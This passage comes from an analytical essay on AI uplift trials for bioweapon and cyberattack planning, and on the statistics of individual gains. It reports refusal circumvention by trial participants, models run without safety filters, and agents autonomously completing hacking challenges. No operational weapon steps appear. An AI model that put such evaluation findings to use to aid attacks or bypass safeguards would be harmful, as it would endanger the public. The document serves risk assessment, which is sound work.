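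The winning team also had an advantage in scoring. It started and finished late, so only four experts rated its plan, and they did not take part in the two-day meeting where experts discussed the other plans and revised their ratings. Those revisions lowered the other teams' ratings by more than half a point on average. Taking half a point off the winning team's score would lower it to about 4.7 and put the team in second place.

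According to Mouton and colleagues, AI did not account for the team's result. They studied the team's chat logs, consulted its members and concluded that the members' skill at getting round refusals had not affected their performance. The biology in the plan came mainly from careful reading of published research, and the team did not rely on the model for the main tactics. More generally, the researchers think that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had AI.

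If they are right, the top scorers would have done about as well with only the internet, so they were not high-gain individuals. The explanation is plausible, but the chat logs can't show what the team would have written without the model. The model may have helped in less obvious ways, such as by saving the team time that its members then spent reading. To separate the team's ability from the effect of AI, RAND would have needed several teams of similar people, some with the model and some without it.

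The runner-up's score is hard to interpret for similar reasons. This team worked on the scenario that the experts considered biologically easiest, and its biology rating was slightly lower than that of the internet-only team in the same scenario (5.50 against 5.75). It scored higher overall because its operational plan was more inventive. In the fourth scenario, the team with model A scored 1.23 points higher than the internet-only team, which had spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise. Because each cell of the table represents only one team, a quirk like this can look like an effect of AI.

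### Novices with the models of 2025

RAND's conclusion applied only to the models of summer 2023, and model A had refused to answer many of its teams' questions. In another RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that newer models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They base this on examples of what the models can do, without a comparison group.

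Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had a comparison group in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and found a large average effect. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with or without AI. Participants working with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers.

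In the headline result, novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This was described as being 4.16 times more accurate, and Gupta and colleagues repeat it as an accuracy uplift in their table of earlier trials. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to what Zhang and colleagues report. That is still a far larger effect than anyone found in 2024.

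Novices with AI also outscored experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, novices with AI averaged 28%, experts 22%, and novices without AI 5%. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while both groups of novices had up to an hour and a half. The extra time may explain some of the AI-assisted novices' lead over the experts, but it can't explain it alone, since novices without AI had just as long.

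The one benchmark on which AI didn't help was a long, multi-step design problem, where the AI group scored 53% and the internet-only group 58%. This was perhaps the task closest to a complete project. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made little difference because they had given everyone the key research paper at the start, so nobody needed help finding it.

For top scorers, Zhang and colleagues provide a chart that shows the average of the top half next to the average of everyone. This helps, but the top half's average can be far below the highest individual score, and only ten people did the written questions. Those ten worked both with and without AI, but each did too few tasks to show reliably who gained most. Judging by the number of tasks, each person did about 40, or roughly 20 with AI. Someone with an accuracy of 17% would get three or four of those 20 right on average, but could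 easily get one or six by luck.

Differences between people could greatly affect how many complete a project with several steps, even if average accuracy stays the same. On a test of practical work with pathogens, novices averaged 41% with AI and 10% without it. Suppose a project required five correct answers in a row, each as hard as a question on that test. If everyone with AI had a 41% chance on each question, 1.2% of them would get all five right. If half had a 66% chance and the other half 16%, the average would still be 41%, but about 6% of the whole group would get all five right, roughly five times as many, and nearly all of them would be in the better half. A real project allows second attempts and its steps are not exam questions, so these percentages are poor estimates of real success rates.

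There is also some evidence about why one person might gain more than another. On several benchmarks, the models did better on their own than the novices who were using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, the novices averaged 25% with AI, while the models alone scored 49%, so a novice who copied the models' answers would have scored about twice the average. Zhang and colleagues observed that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of the others were probably rejecting correct answers. On tasks like these, a person may gain more than others by trusting the models more, without having any special talent.

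Refusals were less of an obstacle than in 2024. About 90% of participants with AI gave no indication of trouble getting past the models' safeguards, whereas RAND's teams had complained about refusals. Some participants may have had trouble and not mentioned it.

### Cyberattack trials

Computer tasks are easier to score than written plans, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at RAND for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to complete three multi-step simulated attacks. Half had AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half did not. The researchers sorted participants by skill, from novices to more technical people.

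On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The effects on completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, so the difference between the groups is only suggestive. If the 18 points are accurate, at least 18% of novices completed the attack with AI but would have failed without it, and most of the others would have had the same result either way. A success-or-failure task makes gains look concentrated even if everyone learned about the same amount from AI.

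Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. When everyone fails, the average effect is close to zero and there are no top scorers to study. The completion rate also doesn't distinguish someone who was one step from finishing from someone who gave up at once, so scores for the individual steps are more informative. AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues describe this as "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. This could be important for determined attackers if the difficulty of starting is the main thing that stops novices.

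Among the people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either. If AI enabled some slower people to finish who would otherwise have failed, their times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the gain. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI ran into them, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages.

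A hacking competition in November 2025 produced more data on strong performers, but without random assignment. The training platform Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges over three days. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, against 46% of the human-only teams, and that the AI teams' advantage in the share of challenges solved was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers the same competition but gives almost the opposite impression. It reports that AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall in the same time, but up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, with weaker results for less skilled teams.

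Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Strong teams can solve most challenges without AI, so their success rate can't improve much, but they can still work much faster with it. That wouldn't explain why AI might hinder beginners. The teams also decided for themselves whether to use AI, and the best AI teams may have been better hackers to begin with. The factor of 4.1 compares elite teams in one group with different elite teams in the other, so it doesn't measure how much any one team gained.

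In the RAND trial, people with eight hours and a chatbot almost always failed the harder challenges. A few months later, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run programs and work through a task on their own. With the newer models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

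Sperisen and colleagues tested agents alone, so they did not measure uplift in people. But if anyone who can install the tool can complete the attack, a new trial should find that almost every novice fails the harder challenges without AI and succeeds with it. The average effect and nearly every individual effect would be close to 100 percentage points, so reporting only the average would miss few unusual cases. Skilled hackers would gain least because they could already complete the attack themselves.

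Real targets are harder than these challenges because they may have defenders who notice an attack and respond. The tests are getting harder, but so far the models have kept up. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, working autonomously, broke into a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute had hardened and that had no deliberately planted attack route.

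## What did the largest laboratory trial show?

Written plans and computer tasks leave out the manual side of biology, which may be the harder part for a beginner. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices do this manual work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The tasks together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes it as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology. Four of the 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

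Nine completions are too few to show whether AI helped. We can learn more from the individual tasks, the steps within them and the participants' conversations with the models.

### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous work

The participants worked on five tasks. They warmed up by measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and multiplying), DNA assembly (joining the right pieces of DNA) and virus production (getting cells to make a virus). In the last task, participants measured how much RNA a sample contained. The virus was harmless and could not replicate on its own, and the other materials were also low-risk.

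Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. They had to choose their supplies from a list that included things they didn't need. They could work on several tasks at once, but had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

To keep the assessors from guessing who had used AI, two couriers collected the samples under secret codes and mixed the two groups' samples together. After the trial, but before learning who had been in which group, the researchers changed one success threshold, cutting the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original figure. They did this because the supplies they had provided were too limited and their own staff could not make more. The change seems reasonable, but with nine completions in total, a different threshold could easily have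 changed the main result.

### Small gains on most tasks

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks:

| Task | AI group | Internet-only group | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
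| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). I would not put much weight on that result, because people dropped out after random assignment, so those who stayed in one group may differ from those who stayed in the other. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks.

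The researchers then split every task except pipetting into steps, for a total of 22. For 21 of these steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group than in the internet-only group. The exception was the final step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin flips, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who finishes a task has also passed all its earlier steps. The 22 steps also leave out a pre-registered milestone for virus production, which 13.0% of the AI group and 13.2% of the internet-only group reached.

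A model of how far each person got summarizes the results better. For each of the four tasks, it gives a probability between 81% and 96% that AI users were more likely to reach a later step. AI therefore probably helped novices get further, though it didn't clearly help them finish. That could matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks, if people can eventually get the remaining steps right by trying again.

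### Why the trial had too little power

Hong and colleagues expected far more people to finish when they planned the trial. Without AI, they assumed success rates of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for DNA assembly and 42% for virus production. If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, 13% of people would complete all three (0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42). The researchers assumed that people who did well at cell culture would tend to do well at virus production too, which raised the figure to 18.8%. The same reasoning gave 40.4% with AI. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

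Experts and superforecasters, surveyed for a companion study, were less optimistic but still expected 12% without AI and 27% with it.

The assumption about cell culture was almost exactly right. The other two were far too high, since only 18% of the internet-only group assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. Because participants had to succeed at all three tasks, these errors compounded, and the base rate was 6.6%, about a third of what the researchers had planned for.

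By the researchers' calculation, the trial had only 36% power at that base rate to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would mean AI raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%. The original plan implied an odds ratio of 2.9. The trial would therefore probably have detected an effect as large as the researchers expected, despite the low base rate, but would probably have missed a doubling of the odds.

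The forecasters clearly overestimated how many percentage points AI would add. They expected 15, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9. They also expected people with AI to be 2.25 times as likely to finish, which remains plausible because the interval for the ratio goes up to 2.62. So they badly underestimated how hard the tasks were for everyone, but may still be right about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

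The percentage-point gain matters more for estimating the number of extra successful attacks. Righetti, who also co-wrote the trial, had used his model of lone attackers to explore what would follow if a trial found a 10-point gain among STEM graduates. This trial found no such gain, using easier tasks and mostly undergraduate participants. In a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, he writes that the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, and that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat because of it. That seems sensible for estimates of the risk from novices using mid-2025 models.

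### What the pooled estimate measures

Since most tasks had few successes, Hong and colleagues combined all five in a Bayesian model after the trial. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible effects and uses the data to update how probable each one is. It produces a credible interval, which, unlike a confidence interval, has a 95% probability of containing the true effect if the model and its starting assumptions are right.

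In outline, the model is

log-odds of success = ease of the task + skill of the person + effect of AI on the task

where the last term applies only to people in the AI group. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding to them multiplies the odds.) The model treats the AI effects on the five tasks as related, and pulls the estimate for each task towards the others. This is useful when a task has few successes, provided that AI really does have similar effects on the different tasks.

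For the three core tasks together, pooling changes the estimated ratio from 0.79 to 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate rises above 1 because the AI group did better on most of the separate tasks. The researchers also used the model to estimate that AI would multiply the success rate on a new task of the same kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The confidence interval for the main outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence.

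Hong and colleagues conclude from this limit that effects larger than 2.62-fold are unlikely. This is reasonable for the average effect on one typical task, but the ratio could be much larger for a whole project because gains compound. If AI doubled the chance of success at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by eight.

The limit also doesn't apply to any one person's gain. According to the methods section, the participant-level models include random effects for skill, which let skill vary from person to person, but none for the effect of AI. That effect can differ between tasks, but the models assume that on any given task AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same factor. If AI doubled the odds, someone with a 5% chance of success would rise to 9.5%, and someone with a 50% chance would rise to 67%. These gains differ in percentage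 points only because the two people started at different levels.

The model cannot represent a high-gain individual whose odds of success AI multiplied by 50. If such a person had been in the AI group and succeeded at everything, the model would have estimated that person's skill as unusually high.

An average effect of 1.42-fold could come from modest gains for everyone or from very large gains for a few people. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the average, so it doesn't rule out very large gains for a few.

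The researchers found that statistical models that allowed for differences in skill predicted the results much better than models that didn't. This is strong evidence that the participants differed in ability, but it doesn't show whether they also differed in how much they gained from AI.

### The nine people who finished

The published results don't describe the nine completers individually, so we don't know how much biology they knew beforehand or how heavily the four who had AI access relied on it.

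All nine were among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early. They also seem to have been good at more than one kind of work. Among the regular attenders with AI, 12 people assembled the DNA and 13 produced the virus. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, we would expect two or three people to do both, but four did. In the internet-only group, 14 people assembled the DNA and 9 produced the virus, so we would expect about two to do both, but five did.

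This fits the idea that a few persistent and able people account for most of the full successes. But the pattern was at least as strong without AI. The four people who finished with AI may have been high-gain individuals or people who would have finished anyway.

Over the eight weeks, people's use of AI ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), with an average of 23 prompts a day. Two people left within 48 hours without using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. As in OpenAI's planning trial, the average effect therefore measures access to AI, not a fixed amount of use. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but they chose how much to use AI, so we can't treat that comparison as an experiment.

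Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

One explanation for the disappointing results is that text can't teach manual skill, which researchers often call tacit knowledge because it is hard to write down. The results for DNA assembly seemed to fit this explanation. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for it, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so most of the failures appeared to happen during the lab work.

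Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), report a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, that challenges this explanation. The researchers read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They found that many people counted as correct had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. When they recounted by what each person used in their last attempt, they got these figures for the AI group:

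| Stage of DNA assembly | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Thirty-one people failed before their manual skill could matter, because they had chosen the wrong DNA or the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%) succeeded. On the original count, the success rate would have been 12 out of 56, or 21%.

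Choosing the DNA requires comparing sequences, not manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that language models often gave wrong advice about this choice, even though they might be expected to do well at it. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

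If better advice had led all 60 people to use the right DNA and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. This estimate is optimistic, because people who spotted the right DNA despite bad advice were probably more able than the rest. Even if the number of people in the AI group who completed all three core tasks had also doubled, from 4 to 8, the difference from the 5 in the internet-only group would not have been statistically significant. The reanalysis gives a good reason to expect more uplift from better models, but it doesn't make the 2025 result evidence of a large effect.

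Models have since improved. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that these models handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. They tested the models' advice, not what novices would achieve with it.

The finding about prompts also matters for who gains. If a model gives good advice only when asked good questions, most of the gains may go to the few people who know how to ask them. A model that also answers vague questions well could help many more people, which would raise the average and might make the gains more even. The 2025 trial may therefore be a poor guide to how much novices would gain from today's models and how evenly those gains would be spread.

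### Would real gains be larger or smaller?

Apart from the models' age, the main reason to think the trial understates real gains is that participants had little chance to get good at using AI. They had one four-hour lesson, and the rules barred them from using their assigned tools or studying the tasks outside the sessions, which totalled 156 hours over eight weeks. An attacker could practise for longer and use tools that others had built on top of the models. Righetti notes that such tools may take months to appear after a model's release, and that four new frontier models came out during the trial.

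Cheating is a less convincing explanation. Four people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI at some point, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Others may have used it without admitting it, but AI use at home would have helped little with supervised laboratory work, so it is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that people rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they and their colleagues at SecureBio judge that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. The trial partly supports them, since 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks. The low success rates on the other core tasks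 suggest that applying such skills is harder.

But if novices can learn these skills without AI, that is a reason to expect a higher base rate, not necessarily a larger uplift. Uplift would be larger only if bad advice, rather than poor manual skill, was holding people back. The reanalysis suggests this was true of many people in the DNA task.

The trial may also have made the work too easy. Participants had a working laboratory and didn't have to buy equipment or hide what they were doing. The researchers simplified some tasks, particularly DNA assembly, and let people do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. According to Active Site, the stand-in virus is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. Because the models' safety filters were off, participants got help that a company might block for an ordinary user.

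These conditions make success in the trial a poor measure of the ability to carry out an attack. They may also have inflated the measured uplift, but this is less clear because they made the work easier for both groups. Blocked requests would reduce the benefit of AI, so switching off the filters probably did inflate the uplift. Supplying the laboratory could have had the opposite effect. If AI is good at helping people find suppliers and set up equipment, doing that work for everyone removed a possible advantage for the AI group. Righetti thinks we don't yet know whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate real effects.

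Everyday laboratory work also involves judging failed experiments and unclear images. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that test how well AI agents interpret raw experimental data. These tasks are closer than a written biology exam to the help a novice needs, but they don't test whether a novice would notice a problem, ask about it and carry out the advice.

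## Can a trial show how much any one person gained?

Four people with AI completed the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, but nobody can tell how many of them would have done so without it. Running the same trial with 10,000 people would not solve this, because each person would still be tested either with AI or without it, and the two groups' results can't be matched person by person.

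Take four people who would score 30, 40, 50 and 60 without AI, and two kinds of AI they might use:

| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Score with an AI that helps everyone | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Score with an AI that helps only A | 70 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

Both kinds of AI produce the scores 40, 50, 60 and 70, though different people get them. A trial on thousands of people like these would therefore look the same whether everyone gained 10 points or a quarter gained 40 points and the rest gained nothing. The median gain is 10 points in the first case and zero in the second. Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994), in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, show that unless everyone responds in the same way, even an ideal experiment generally determines only the average gain, not the median gain or how gains vary.

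### Success or failure

When the outcome is success or failure, there are four types of participant. Some would succeed with or without AI, and some would fail either way. AI enables a third type, who succeed with it but would fail without it. It hinders the remaining type, who fail with it but would succeed without it. The AI group's success rate, p1, is the share who always succeed plus the share AI enables. The internet-only group's rate, p0, is the share who always succeed plus the share AI hinders. Subtracting one from the other gives

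enabled share − hindered share = p1 − p0

A trial can estimate this difference but not the two shares separately. It does put limits on them, though. The people AI enables all succeed with it, so their share can't be larger than p1. They also all fail without it, so their share can't be larger than 1 − p0. And since the hindered share can't be negative, the enabled share must be at least p1 − p0. Therefore

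max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ enabled share ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

Swapping p1 and p0 gives the limits for the hindered share. Every value within the limits fits the two success rates, so only extra assumptions or extra data can narrow the range. These are the ranges for two of the results from the laboratory trial:

| | AI group | Internet-only group | Succeed only because of AI | Fail only because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
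| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0% to 5.2% | 1.4% to 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 14% to 45% | 0% to 31% |

All four people in the AI group who completed the core tasks might have done so without AI. The results are equally consistent with all four needing AI, if AI also caused about as many other people to fail. The share of the AI group who finished only because of AI could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 5.2%. That range includes 1%, so the trial neither supports nor rules out the worry that AI makes the difference for one person in 100.

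The table also ignores sampling error by treating the observed success rates as the true ones. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.4% to 12.8% (an exact 95% interval). The share who succeed only because of AI could therefore be as high as about 13%. The share who fail only because of AI could be as high as 15% or as low as zero, since the difference between the groups could easily be due to luck. The 14% minimum for cell culture falls to zero for the same reason.

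Sampling error can widen such ranges a lot even in larger trials. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (2022) uses data from a trial that gave 296 adults with depression either an antidepressant or a placebo. Based on the trial's summary statistics, choosing the better treatment for each patient could improve outcomes by 0 to 6.43 points on a depression scale. Allowing for sampling error raises the upper limit to 12.25. Including more patients would bring that limit down towards 6.43, but not below it.

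If we assume that AI never hinders anyone, we get a single answer, because the enabled share equals the average effect, p1 − p0. In the laboratory trial, the 95% interval for that difference would limit the share to 6.9%. But the assumption is hard to defend for the models of 2025, which often gave novices wrong advice about which DNA to use. Someone who would have found the right DNA in a published paper may have trusted the model instead. A trial can cast doubt on the assumption if the AI group does clearly worse, but it can't prove the assumption true. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that even a randomised trial can't identify the probability of benefit without strong, untestable assumptions, and that people commonly misunderstand this.

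The ranges are narrow when very few people succeed without AI and nearly everyone succeeds with it. If 2% of people succeeded without AI and 98% succeeded with it, then between 96% and 98% of people must have needed AI to succeed. Trials of today's cyberattack agents might well produce such results.

### Limits on gains in scores

Scores contain more information than success rates, but they still leave much about individual gains unknown. A.N. Kolmogorov asked what we can know about the sum of two random quantities if we know how each is distributed but not how they are related. G.D. Makarov solved the problem in 1981 by deriving limits now called the Makarov bounds, which also work for differences, such as a score with AI minus a score without it. In *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, Fan and Park (2010) developed ways to estimate these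 bounds from experimental data.

The upper limit is easy to derive. Suppose we want to know how many people gain more than 3 points on a rated plan. Anyone who scores at most 5.75 with AI and at least 2.75 without it has gained no more than 3 points. So everyone who gains more than that must either score above 5.75 with AI or below 2.75 without it. A trial estimates both of these shares, and the share with large gains can't be more than their sum. The same argument works for any two scores 3 points apart, so we can try every pair and keep the lowest limit. For a gain of more than δ (delta) points,

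share gaining more than δ ≤ minimum over y of [P(Y(1) > y) + P(Y(0) < y − δ)]

For the lower limit, we look for people who must have gained a lot. Anyone who scores above y with AI and no more than y − δ without it has gained more than δ. If the shares of people meeting these two conditions add up to more than 100%, some people must meet both:

share gaining more than δ ≥ maximum over y of [P(Y(1) > y) + P(Y(0) ≤ y − δ) − 1]

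If the right-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero.

Say that scores follow a normal distribution with an SD of 1.5 in both groups, and that the mean is 4 without AI and 4.5 with it. The bounds are then:

| Gain | Smallest possible share | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0 points | 13% | 100% |
| More than 3 points | 0% | 40% |
| More than 5 points | 0% | 13% |

These limits assume we know both distributions perfectly. Even then, an average gain of half a point could mean that nobody gained more than 3 points or that 40% of people did. For 40% to gain that much, many others would have to score lower with AI. If AI never lowered anyone's score, at most one person in six could gain 3 points or more, because otherwise the average would be above half a point. At most one in ten could gain 5 points or more.

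The shares in the right-hand column also can't all be true at once, since together they would imply an average gain of about 1.5 points. Firpo and Ridder (2007), in *Bounding the Distribution of Treatment Effects*, use the known average to get more informative bounds. Fan and Park's formulas are for continuous scores, not ratings from 1 to 9. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, give versions that also work when many people have the same score.

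The bounds are often just as wide with real data. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) finds that the share of borrowers who benefited from structured payments in an experiment was somewhere between 28% and 96%. *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997) likewise found that classical inequalities of this kind were not very informative. In their earlier paper, Heckman, Smith and Clements studied women's earnings and employment in a job-training experiment, and to get plausible results they had to assume that people who would do well without the training would mostly do well with it too.

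Testing participants before the trial can narrow the range for the share of people whom AI enabled to succeed. Suppose half of the participants succeed both with and without AI access, so AI could have enabled anywhere from 0% to 50% of them. Now suppose an entry test had split them into a strong half, of whom 90% succeed with or without AI, and a weak half, of whom 10% do. AI could have enabled at most 10% of the strong half, because only 10% of them fail without it, and at most 10% of the weak half, because only 10% of them succeed with it. The upper limit for everyone therefore falls from 50% to 10%. Fan and Park show that using participants' characteristics generally tightens the bounds. The better an entry test predicts how people would do without AI, the more researchers can learn from a trial about their gains.

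Some results would even prove that high-gain individuals exist. In the earlier example of concentrated gains, AI lifts 10 people in 1,000 above 120, while nobody scores above 60 alone. The lower limit then shows that at least 1% of people gained more than 60 points. But to conclude this from a real trial, researchers would have to be confident that nobody reaches such scores without AI. If 1% of people would score above 120 without AI, an internet-only group of 76 has about a 47% chance of including none of them. The researchers could then credit AI for high scores that people would have achieved without it.

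### Quantile effects

Researchers can also compare the two groups percentile by percentile. They subtract the median score without AI from the median score with it, then do the same at other percentiles, such as the 10th and 90th. Each difference is called a quantile effect.

Quantile effects equal individual gains only if AI leaves people's ranking unchanged (rank preservation), so that the person who would come tenth without AI also comes tenth with it. Otherwise, the quantile effect at the 90th percentile may not be the gain of a strong participant. In the example of persons A to D, every quantile effect is 10 points with both kinds of AI, even when A gains 40 points and nobody else gains anything.

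AI probably changes the ranking to some extent. Deferring to the models seemed to help in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, and the most deferential people are not necessarily the best at biology. But Hong and colleagues found that nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture about equally well in both groups, with odds ratios of 1.95 without AI and 1.84 with it. This suggests that some of the same abilities matter with or without AI, but rank preservation requires everyone to keep exactly the same place.

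Even if participants would rank the same with or without AI (rank preservation), the effect at the 90th percentile of scores need not be the 90th percentile of gains. Fan and Park show that the two match when gains also increase with rank. If AI helps weak participants most, the largest gains are near the bottom of the score distribution, and researchers who look only at top scorers will miss them.

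Quantile effects can still show a lot that the average does not. Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006), in *What Mean Impacts Miss*, used them to study a welfare reform in Connecticut. The experiment had randomly assigned about 4,800 cases to the old rules or to a programme called Jobs First. Jobs First let people earn up to the poverty line without losing benefits, but limited benefits to 21 months unless they got an extension or exemption.

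Once the time limit began to apply, the programme's average effect on income was only $14 per quarter. But the quantile effects ranged from a loss of $300 in the lower half of the distribution to a gain of $300 in the upper half. Bitler and colleagues concluded that some women had gained and others had lost, but they could not say which ones, because the programme might have changed how the women ranked by income.

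This conclusion doesn't depend on rank preservation. If everyone had gained less than $300, every percentile would have risen by less than $300. A quantile effect of $300 therefore means that, sampling error aside, some people gained $300 or more. Likewise, the largest quantile effect in an uplift trial would be a minimum for the largest individual gain, which could be higher, as the example of person A shows.

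Bitler and colleagues also left the 98th and 99th percentiles out of their charts because the estimates were too noisy, even with more than 33,000 quarterly observations in the early period alone. An AI group of 77 people has only about eight above its 90th percentile, so estimates of its quantile effects are least reliable near the top. That is where researchers would look for people who might pass a high success threshold.

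### Comparing the spread of scores

If AI adds the same amount to everyone's score, it moves the whole distribution up without changing its spread. A difference in variance (the square of the SD) between the groups therefore proves that individual effects vary, provided it isn't due to chance. But equal variances do not prove that everyone gains the same amount. In the example of persons A to D, the scores have the same variance with both kinds of AI. The reason is clear from the formula

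Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(gain) + 2 × Cov(Y(0), gain)

If people who would do badly without AI gain the most from it, the covariance between unaided performance and gain is negative and can cancel out the variance of the gains. So an AI that helps struggling novices most might leave the overall spread of performance unchanged, or even reduce it, even though some people gain a great deal.

The two SDs also limit how much individual gains can vary. The SD of the gains must be at least the difference between the two groups' SDs and at most their sum. If the scores have an SD of 1.5 in both groups, the SD of the gains can be anywhere from 0 to 3 points. If AI raises the SD of its group to 2, the SD of the gains must be at least 0.5. That proves the gains vary, but it doesn't show whether a few people gain a lot or many people gain slightly different amounts.

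Fan and Park credit Heckman and colleagues with a test of whether everyone gained equally, based on the smallest variance in gains that the data allow. Sometimes no formal test is needed. In the first seven quarters of the Connecticut experiment, Jobs First raised average earnings by $82 per quarter. If everyone had gained $82, everyone in the programme would have earned at least that much each quarter, but earnings were zero in 48% of the quarterly records. An uplift trial could use the same check. If AI raises the average score but many people in the AI group still get the lowest possible mark, the gains are not the same for everyone.

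A difference in spread can also come from the scoring. If experts find AI-assisted plans harder to judge, their ratings of those plans will vary more even if the plans' true quality does not. A maximum score reduces the spread, because the best plans get similar scores even if their quality differs.

### Testing the same person with and without AI

An obvious remedy for having only one result per person is a crossover trial, in which each participant does one task with AI and a similar task without it. Half the participants start with AI and half start without it. Researchers can then calculate a difference for each person.

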